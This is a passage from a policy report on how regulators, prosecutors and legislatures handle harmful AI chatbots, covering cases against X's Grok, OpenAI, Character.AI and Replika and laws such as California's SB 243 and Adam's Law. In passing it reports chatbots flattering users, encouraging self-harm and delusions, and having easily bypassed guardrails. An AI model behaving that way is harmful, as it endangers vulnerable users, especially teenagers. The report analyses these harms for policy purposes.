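The Commission had already asked X for information about Grok on 19 September 2025, including about that summer's antisemitic posts, according to the press text in IT-Online. The request did not prevent the December images. An authority that already has questions about a product could ask to see its next major feature before release, but it would need enough engineers to examine it.

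French prosecutors can go further than either regulator. *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that they began investigating X in 2025 over alleged manipulation of its algorithm, then added Grok's Holocaust denial and later the sexual images. After the search in February, they summoned Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, to voluntary interviews in April, but Musk did not appear. In May the prosecutors asked investigating judges to place both and three companies under formal investigation, by warrant if necessary. A formal investigation comes before any trial, and the judges may decide there is no case. X "categorically denies any wrongdoing", and Musk called the search a political attack.

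Anyone can look at the images Grok posted, but it is much harder to prove that someone manipulated an algorithm for political ends. Because one investigation covers both, a weak case on the algorithm would lend credibility to the accusation that the investigation is politically motivated, even where the evidence on the images is good.

### The data-protection route

Data protection authorities acted against chatbots before most other regulators did. Chatbot companies nearly always handle personal data, both in training and in conversation, so these authorities can act without having to show that a chatbot is a social network or a search engine. If an authority orders a company to stop processing people's data, the company usually has to switch off the service in that country.

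In December 2020 the South Korean start-up Scatter Lab launched Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student. The company withdrew it within three weeks, after it had made hateful remarks about lesbians and people with disabilities. Scatter Lab had trained it on private messages that about 600,000 people had submitted to the company's other apps, including one that analysed romantic relationships. In April 2021 South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission imposed penalties of 103.3 million won, then roughly $93,000, for how the company had obtained the messages, not for the chatbot's remarks. Scatter Lab had told users that their data might help to develop new services, but the commission decided that this did not amount to consent to train a chatbot.

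Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an emergency order against ChatGPT on 30 March 2023. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models and no way of checking users' ages. OpenAI blocked Italian users almost immediately. The Garante then set out conditions for lifting the order, and the service returned on 28 April with a fuller privacy notice, an age question and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training.

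In December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine and ordered OpenAI to run a public information campaign. OpenAI called the amount disproportionate and appealed, and a court in Rome annulled the decision in March 2026. The changes of April 2023 had by then been in place for almost three years. Italy has had less freedom to act since February 2024, when OpenAI made Ireland its European base, which gives the Irish authority the leading role in such cases.

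The Garante had acted even earlier against Replika, a companion chatbot made by the American company Luka. In February 2023 it ordered Luka to stop processing Italians' data, citing the risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people and the lack of a real age check. In 2025 it fined Luka €5 million and found that Replika's age checks were still deficient.

In the Grok case, Britain's data protection authority is examining X and xAI, and Ireland's is investigating X. Canada's privacy commissioner reached a conclusion within about five months, but he could not impose a fine under the privacy law then in force.

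### From an FTC inquiry to state lawsuits

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can order companies to report on their business without accusing them of anything. On 11 September 2025 it sent such orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It wanted to know how they test companion chatbots for harm to children, enforce age limits, make money from engagement and use what people tell the chatbots. The companies have to answer, but the orders do not require them to change anything.

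Character.AI announced its ban on open-ended chats for minors seven weeks later, when it was also facing lawsuits and bad press. The FTC does not appear to have published findings from the inquiry yet. That would not be unusual, since a similar study of social media and video services began in December 2020 and the report came out in September 2024. If the FTC suspects lawbreaking, it can open a separate case, but it can seldom fine a company for a first deceptive or unfair practice.

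States have moved faster, and on 8 January 2026 Kentucky became the first to sue a companion chatbot company. Its attorney general, Russell Coleman, alleges that Character Technologies' app exposed children to sexual content and encouraged self-harm, and that the company misled families about the app's safety and mishandled their data. The company said it had invested heavily in safety for younger users. It had already barred minors from open-ended chats, so much of the case concerns conduct before that change.

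Kentucky's consumer law allows a penalty of up to $2,000 for each wilful violation, so the maximum total depends on how the court counts violations. It would be $20 million if misleading each of 10,000 users is a separate violation, but $2,000 if a single misleading advertisement counts as one violation.

Florida is the only state known to have used both civil and criminal powers against OpenAI. In April 2026 Attorney General James Uthmeier opened a criminal investigation into the company's role in the mass shooting at Florida State University a year earlier. The state filed a civil suit over ChatGPT's safety in June. OpenAI denies responsibility for the shooting.

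To win a conviction, prosecutors would have to prove their case beyond reasonable doubt. Most serious crimes also require intent, knowledge or recklessness, which the law does not attribute to a chatbot. Prosecutors would have to show that someone running the company had such a state of mind, for instance a manager who read a warning about violent users and chose to ignore it. No charges appear to have followed so far. The investigation may still be valuable because prosecutors can use it to compel OpenAI to produce internal documents, but the public will learn nothing from them if they stay in a prosecutor's file.

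### Eight suits over claims of safety

On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in its own courts. Their main allegation is that OpenAI claimed without basis that harmful products were safe (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states emphasize what the company told parents. As evidence of a false appearance of safety, they cite the app's age rating of 12 or 13 and up, guardrails that users can easily get around, and an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research.

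The harms alleged by the states suing OpenAI include help with suicide and violence, dangerous medical advice, encouragement of delusions and poor tax advice. The states also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent, and they object to AI agents that break into computer systems (Fortune, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026). Iowa brings a separate claim over the testing of such agents.

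A state that sues OpenAI for deception avoids several obstacles that bereaved families face. It has to show that OpenAI made a misleading statement that would matter to consumers, but it usually does not have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death. OpenAI will find it harder to invoke free speech, since the First Amendment does not protect false advertising. Section 230 is also a weak defence, because OpenAI wrote its own safety claims.

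But the states have to identify statements precise enough to be false. American courts often dismiss vague praise such as "trustworthy" as puffery, meaning sales talk that no reasonable customer relies on. An age rating or a promise to alert parents is more specific. OpenAI can also point to its public admission in August 2025 that its safeguards become less reliable in long conversations. This makes it harder to argue that the company later hid the weakness, although it also proves that the company knew about it.

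A company can also stop deceiving people without making its product safer. If OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as unsuitable for anyone under 18 but left the model unchanged, it would address much of the complaint about misleading parents, but millions of teenagers would still be using the same product. The remedies therefore matter as much as the verdict, and the states want courts to order changes to ChatGPT and stronger protections for users, as well as penalties and damages, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

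Some of the suits also ask for limits on self-improving AI models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. No accepted test for this exists, and a county judge is poorly equipped to create one. An order requiring OpenAI to publish the error rates of its protections for teenagers would be more modest and far easier to enforce.

In a statement quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI responded that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other products lack, including parental controls and break reminders. It conceded that no system is perfect and said it wanted to work with the states on policies for the whole industry. Industry-wide policies are a reasonable aim, since teenagers may move to a worse chatbot if rules bind only one company. But the protections OpenAI introduced in August 2026 do not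 show whether its earlier claims were true.

Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, and the group is much smaller than the 42 who joined the litigation against Meta in 2023. The states are following the strategy that won $942 million from Meta. They share lawyers and long passages of text, which saves money. But with Florida's case, nine state courts will separately consider many of the same claims, so OpenAI could face conflicting orders about the same product. For example, one court might require ChatGPT to end a conversation about suicide, while another requires it to continue the conversation until a human takes over.

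### Advantages over private lawsuits

Public authorities can act on harms that private lawsuits miss. A woman whose photo Grok altered may not know who made the request, may live in another country, and may not want to relive the humiliation in court. Ofcom could open its case without any action from her. An authority can also seek changes that apply to every user, whereas a family that settles has usually resolved only its own claim. Authorities also have less reason to accept a secret settlement, because officials have to justify the outcome to the public.

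Injured people often get nothing from state enforcement, since fines normally go to the state. States can ask for refunds or damages on behalf of consumers, but the parents of a child who died would still have to bring their own case. Documents that a state obtains and makes public may supply evidence the family lacks.

### Borders, politics and unsuitable laws

Authorities can mostly act only within their own country. French authorities can search an office in Paris, but many of the documents and decision-makers in the Grok case are in the United States. The US Justice Department reportedly refused to help the French investigation (Washington Examiner's *French authorities elevate Musk and X investigation to criminal inquiry*). A country can block a chatbot without foreign help, but this also cuts off people who use it harmlessly. Ofcom would have to persuade a court that ordering internet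 providers to block access was proportionate, and it does not expect to seek such orders routinely because of their effect on free expression.

Vergnolle reports that the American administration is putting intense pressure on European regulators to scale back their enforcement of the DSA. When Britain's prime minister raised the possibility of a ban on X, a member of the US Congress called for sanctions against Britain. American attorneys general, most of whom are elected, also face political pressure at home, and announcing a case about endangered children is popular years before a judge tests the claims. The allegations may still be true, but voters should judge the suits by what they change.

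Limited resources also constrain regulators, though less visibly. In each case, Ofcom or the Commission has to examine the company's records, answer its lawyers, prepare a decision that can survive an appeal, and then check the remedy. An authority that can handle only three such cases at a time will probably choose the largest platforms over a small companion app with 50,000 teenage users.

*Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) describes weaknesses in the EU's rules on sexual deepfakes. The strictest duties apply to the largest platforms, while most of the harm occurs on small and often foreign sites. The rules also act only after the harm, rely on victims to find and report the images, and set no fixed deadline for removal, whereas the United States and the United Kingdom now require removal within 48 hours. Even 48 hours is a long time when a picture can spread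 in minutes, so it would have been better to stop Grok from generating the images than to remove them afterwards. Since 2 December the EU has banned AI systems that make such images, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*.

Vergnolle doubts that adding rules is better than vigorously enforcing those the EU already has. She has a good case for Grok on X, because the duty to assess risks existed before the scandal and X's reports ignored the chatbot. Her argument works less well in Britain, where the Online Safety Act covers search services, services that publish pornography and services on which users share content. Ofcom can investigate X if Grok posts an illegal picture there, but it cannot investigate the creation of the same picture for one user of the separate Grok app, even though the model is the same. Ofcom therefore opened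 a case against X but not against xAI.

The gap is wider for companion chatbots, which mostly talk to one person at a time. Ofcom is investigating Novi, which offers AI companion characters, but only over whether it has the age checks required for pornographic material, according to GRC Report's *Ofcom Turns Up the Heat on AI & Platform Safety*. If one of those characters urged a lonely adult to stop seeing friends, but did not search the web or produce pornography, Ofcom could not take action under the Online Safety Act.

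## Laws that set specific duties for chatbots

American states have tried to close gaps like this one with laws written for companion chatbots. New York passed the first in May 2025 as part of its budget, and California followed in October. Sixteen states had chatbot laws by the end of July 2026, according to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), which advises Virginia's legislature.

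### How incidents became statutes in California

California considered two bills in 2025, while families were suing Character.AI and OpenAI. SB 243 required warnings and crisis protocols. AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that was "foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm or violence, or of engaging in sexually explicit conversation. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 in October and vetoed AB 1064, which he feared could amount to a ban on chatbots for minors.

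His concern about the word "capable" was reasonable. Developers cannot show that a chatbot will never encourage self-harm, and they can foresee that it occasionally might, so the only safe way to comply would have been to exclude minors.

Newsom promised a new bill for the next year. Before the legislature produced one, OpenAI and Common Sense Media, the sponsor of AB 1064, proposed a ballot measure. They halted the effort after child safety groups objected that such rules should go through the legislature. The later bill, SB 1119, still built on their framework, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026). In making its case for legislation, the committee lists deaths and attacks, including Adam Raine's death, the death of the 13-year-old in Colorado and the attack in Tumbler Ridge. Newsom signed the bill on 10 September 2026 as Adam's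 Law.

### SB 243 clause by clause

SB 243 has applied since 1 January 2026 to anyone who offers a companion chatbot platform to users in California. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses, is "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. The act exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, video game characters that discuss only the game, and simple voice assistants.

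ChatGPT is probably covered, since many people use it for much more than work. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that compliance may depend on subjective judgements, such as whether a customer's repeated chats with a company's bot count as "sustained".

**Disclosure.** The operator must state clearly that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. This test gives the least protection to people like Thongbue Wongbandue, whose episodes of confusion could lead him to believe things a reasonable person would not.

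**Suicide and self-harm.** An operator may not let its chatbot talk to users unless it maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include a referral to a crisis service when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, and the operator must publish details of the protocol. Because the duty is to maintain a protocol, a single missed referral does not obviously break the law. The act would not have settled the dispute over Adam Raine, because his parents object to what ChatGPT wrote between its referrals.

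**Minors.** If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI and remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. A teenager who chats for just under three hours every evening would never see the reminder. The operator must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. That wording might not cover explicit written role-play. A bigger weakness is that these duties apply only if the operator knows the user is a minor, which gives companies a reason not to find out. The act also requires operators to warn all users that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.

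**Annual reports.** From 1 July 2027, operators must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many crisis referrals they issued and what protocols they use. The office will publish the data. Without knowing how many people needed a referral, readers can't tell whether 100,000 referrals reached nearly all of them or only a tenth.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. Recovering the fees makes it practical for a lawyer to take a case worth a few thousand dollars. If someone died, the family would claim actual damages and would still have to prove that the violation caused the death.

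Late amendments to SB 243 significantly narrowed its requirements, added exemptions and removed independent audits, according to the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025). JCOTS notes that several advocacy groups then withdrew their support. No court appears to have decided a claim under the law yet.

### What Adam's Law changes

Adam's Law replaces SB 243's rules for known minors with a much longer list. Operators must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that phones and other devices will collect the user's age when someone sets them up and pass an age bracket to apps. Operators will need another method for chatbots used through a web browser, and a self-declared age would not be enough under the state's proposed regulations.

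Most of the other duties start on 1 July 2027. They apply only to operators that admit children, and the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) sets out several kinds:

- Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, the operator must assess the risk of physical, financial, severe psychological and other specified harm to children, and reasonably mitigate the risks it finds.
- By default, the chatbot may not draw on earlier conversations or send push notifications, and a child may use it for one hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings.
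- The operator must take reasonable measures against 14 behaviours, including simulated romantic interest, excessive flattery, claims to be conscious and advice to hide use from parents.
- If the operator identifies a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must alert a linked parent or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line.
- After such an alert, or if it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must keep the relevant records for at least three years.

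Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, writes that operators will have to alert parents, but the law's text lets them choose the crisis line instead. That option is sensible for a teenager who is in danger at home. The duty to keep records also helps families, who may not find out about the chats for months.

OpenAI might have caught the flattery in ChatGPT's April 2025 update through the risk assessment, because it would have had to describe how it had evaluated severe psychological harm to children. It could still have chosen weak tests. Independent auditors are supposed to guard against that, but the first audits are not due until 2029, and companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032.

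The exemption saves start-ups a considerable expense, but it probably covers most companies that specialise in companion chatbots. In a study cited by JCOTS, companion chatbots responded appropriately to simulated adolescent health emergencies in 22.2% of cases, compared with more than 80% for general-purpose chatbots. The small companies may therefore need audits most.

The legislature weakened this bill too. The June version described by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection required annual audits, gave researchers access to anonymised audit data and allowed punitive damages. The final text has none of these provisions.

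The dates also leave a gap, because SB 243's rules for minors end on 1 January 2027, six months before most of their replacements take effect. Companies are unlikely to remove break reminders for those six months, but under the wording of the two acts California could not stop them. The general crisis protocol still applies during the gap.

### Different designs in New York and Colorado

New York's 2025 law defines an AI companion more narrowly than California's does. According to the text in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025), the system must be designed to simulate a relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotions and sustaining a dialogue on personal matters. The law also exempts systems that companies primarily design and market for efficiency, research or technical assistance. OpenAI could argue that this exempts ChatGPT, even if lonely users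 treat it as a companion.

The law protects adults as well as children. Every user must receive a notice that they are not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation (though no more than once a day) and at least every three hours after that.

A second New York law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, bans a dozen "unsafe" chatbot features for users under 18 from 1 January 2027, including posing as a human and encouraging self-harm. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, reports that the attorney general can ask a court to shut down the chatbot or have data destroyed. Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026) adds that the state will set up a public website for complaints. LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, reports that companies must offer users several ways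 to prove their age, at least one of them without a government identity document, and must delete the age data afterwards.

Eichen and Leong report that Colorado's 2026 law requires age estimation for any publicly available conversational AI service, so it doesn't depend on a definition of a companion chatbot. This makes the law harder to evade, but it also means checking the ages of people who only use chatbots for tasks such as editing spreadsheets.

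| Law | Chatbots covered | Main duties | Who enforces it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 2025 | Those designed to simulate a relationship | Crisis referrals, notices to all users | Attorney general | Up to $15,000 a day |
| California, SB 243 | Those capable of meeting social needs | Crisis protocol, disclosure, annual reports | Injured people | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation |
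| California, Adam's Law | The same, if they admit children | Risk assessments, default limits, audits | Public prosecutors, harmed children and their parents | Up to $5,000 per child if negligent, $15,000 if intentional; actual damages |
| New York, 2026 | Companion chatbots used by minors | No "unsafe" features, age checks | Attorney general | Up to $25,000; possible shutdown |

Adam's Law counts penalties per child, so a negligent violation that affects 10,000 children could cost a company $50 million. By comparison, a company that breaks New York's 2025 law for a whole year risks about $5.5 million.

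### Approaches outside the United States

Laws and proposals differ most on what a chatbot should do when a user mentions suicide. California requires the chatbot to refer the user to crisis services but lets the conversation continue. Canada's proposed Safe Social Media Act would require the chatbot to end the conversation. Draft rules issued by China's internet regulator in December 2025 would require a human to take over the conversation and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

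A human takeover is the most attractive of these options if the person is competent and available, but it is by far the most expensive and requires someone to read the chat. Canada's rule removes the risk that the chatbot makes things worse, but if a court reads the rule broadly, it also ends the conversation for a user who mentions an old suicide attempt and is in no danger. California's approach is better for people who would not call a hotline, if the chatbot's next answers are safe.

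Australia focuses on the content children can see. Under industry codes that took effect in March 2026, companion chatbots that can produce sexual material or content encouraging self-harm must check users' ages and keep such content from children. Industry bodies drafted the codes, but the eSafety Commissioner can enforce them with fines of up to A$49.5 million. Emotional dependence that involves no prohibited content is harder to address through these codes, whereas Adam's Law at least limits hours of use and flattery.

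### Bills in Congress and the threat to state laws

Congress has not passed a chatbot law. JCOTS lists four main proposals as of August 2026:

- The GUARD Act would ban AI companions for minors and require age verification. It had been introduced but had not passed either chamber.
- The CHATBOT Act would prohibit advertising that implies a chatbot has a professional licence. It was at the same stage.
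- The SAFE BOTs Act would require disclosures, a break reminder after three hours and a crisis policy for minors. It would also order a four-year study of chatbots' effects on minors' mental health. It, too, had only been introduced.
- The Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act covers many online services and would require similar disclosures, crisis resources and break reminders. It had passed the House of Representatives.

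At the end of November there was still no federal duty to test chatbots for child safety, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation.

The SAFE BOTs Act would also stop states from regulating the same matters. Its duties resemble the parts of SB 243 that California has just replaced as inadequate. If it passed in that form, companies could argue that it overrides much of Adam's Law. A single national standard would spare companies from following 16 or more different laws, but if it were weaker than those laws, people would lose the stronger protections their states had adopted.

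In December 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that discourages burdensome state AI laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and this one makes an exception for child safety. JCOTS reports that several states focused on minors because of this exception. It may also help explain why the newest laws offer so little to adults, although many of the known delusions and deaths involved adults.

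### Detailed rules, bans or a duty of care

With detailed rules, a company knows exactly what to do, and anyone with a test account can check whether a notice appears after three hours. But lawmakers can only write such rules for dangers they already know about. SB 243 does not mention flattery, even though the sycophantic ChatGPT update came out six months before Newsom signed the bill.

Bans for minors are simple and also cover unknown dangers, but it is hard to define what they should ban. The GUARD Act targets AI companions, but in a survey cited by JCOTS, 59% of American teenagers used ChatGPT and 9% used Character.AI. Among people in Britain who had sought emotional support from AI, only 5% had used a product marketed for companionship. A ban on companion apps would therefore miss most of the use, and extending it to everything that can act as a companion would also take away a homework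 tool.

Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a general duty of care that would require developers and deployers to take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harm to minors when designing, developing and operating a chatbot. They would have to demonstrate compliance through safety evaluations with public results, and families could sue companies that fell short. The group argues that under such a law OpenAI could likely have caught the missing crisis referrals in ChatGPT for Teens before launch. This is plausible, because outsiders found the problem with a few thousand prompts.

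A duty of care can cover new products without a new statute, but a company may not learn what counts as reasonable until a court rules years later. That uncertainty might lead cautious companies to exclude teenagers altogether and reckless ones to risk being held liable. Published test standards and a few fixed rules for well-understood dangers would reduce the uncertainty. Adam's Law already combines a duty of care with fixed rules to some extent, because it requires operators to mitigate foreseeable risks and adds specific limits.

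The People-First Chatbot Bill, a model for state legislatures, focuses more on liability. EPIC, an American privacy group, wrote it with the Consumer Federation of America and the children's group Fairplay, and more than 70 organisations have endorsed it. It treats chatbots as products and holds their makers liable for injuries, which would settle by statute one of the questions left open when Megan Garcia's case ended. Unlike a duty of care limited to minors, these liability rules would also help adults injured by a chatbot. The bill also bans training on minors' chats, requires adults' consent for training on theirs, and restricts the use of conversations for advertising.

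One of opponents' three main objections is free speech, since a rule against flattery or romantic language regulates words. Time limits and restrictions on memory should be easier to defend, and JCOTS recommends targeting design rather than content. JCOTS considers it too early to say whether companies will challenge the state laws on free speech grounds.

Privacy is a stronger objection to age checks than to the rest of these laws, because the checks cover adults too. California lets operators skip the checks if they treat every user as a child. Few operators of general chatbots are likely to do this, because adults would then be limited to two hours a day until they proved their age. A signal that reveals only an age bracket is a reasonable compromise, although it fails when a child borrows a parent's phone.

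The last objection is cost. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called the June version of Adam's Law overly prescriptive and burdensome, and the American Innovators Network said it would affect start-ups disproportionately. Fixed costs do weigh more on small companies, which justifies shared test suites and simpler paperwork for them, but a teenager in crisis needs a safe answer whatever the company's revenue. OpenAI, which can easily afford to comply, supported the law.

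### Legislating before the evidence is in

JCOTS found little scientific evidence that chatbots' design causes emotional harm at the population level. Most studies are small, short or unrepresentative, and the products change while researchers study them. In one study, 19 people who reported severe psychological harm supplied more than 390,000 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm in only 56.4% of cases in which users disclosed suicidal thoughts, and facilitated or encouraged it in almost 10%. The researchers had chosen people who were already harmed, so these percentages do not apply to ordinary users.

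However, some evidence suggests that chatbots can help young people. In one study, young people rated ChatGPT's answers as more relevant and useful than those of health professionals. In a survey, nearly 40% of teenagers who use companion chatbots said they had applied social skills practised with the chatbot in real life. Strict limits could deprive these teenagers of such benefits, or push them towards apps that ignore the law.

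Waiting also has drawbacks. JCOTS compares chatbots with social media, where companies' voluntary commitments were largely ineffective and the lack of public data delayed action for years. Research on whether social media harms teenagers in general is still inconclusive. The commission therefore recommends legislating now, with mandatory reporting and a review of the data after one year.

This is a good argument for some rules and a weaker one for others. Population studies are poor at detecting rare disasters. If chatbots contributed to one death per million teenage users, the expected number of deaths in a study of 3,000 teenagers would be 0.003. The lack of proof from such studies is therefore no reason to delay a crisis protocol, which has almost no effect on users who are not in crisis. A two-hour daily limit affects every teenager, including those who benefit from chatbots, so it needs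 better evidence about typical users, and California's choice of two hours rather than one or four is largely a guess.

Virginia has not passed a law yet. One of the two bills that prompted the study, SB 796, would have required large operators to report deaths, suicide attempts and severe injuries linked to a chatbot to the attorney general within 15 days. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do not require such reports for individual cases. These reports would supply some of the missing evidence.

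No published evaluation appears to show whether any of these laws has changed a product or reduced harm. Character.AI announced its ban on open-ended chats for minors 16 days after Newsom signed SB 243, but it had other reasons to act. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens before Adam's Law passed. Comparing states will not help much, because companies often change a product for the whole country at once. Researchers could instead run the same test conversations shortly before and after 1 July 2027, when California's new limits begin, and repeat them a year later to see whether any improvement lasted.
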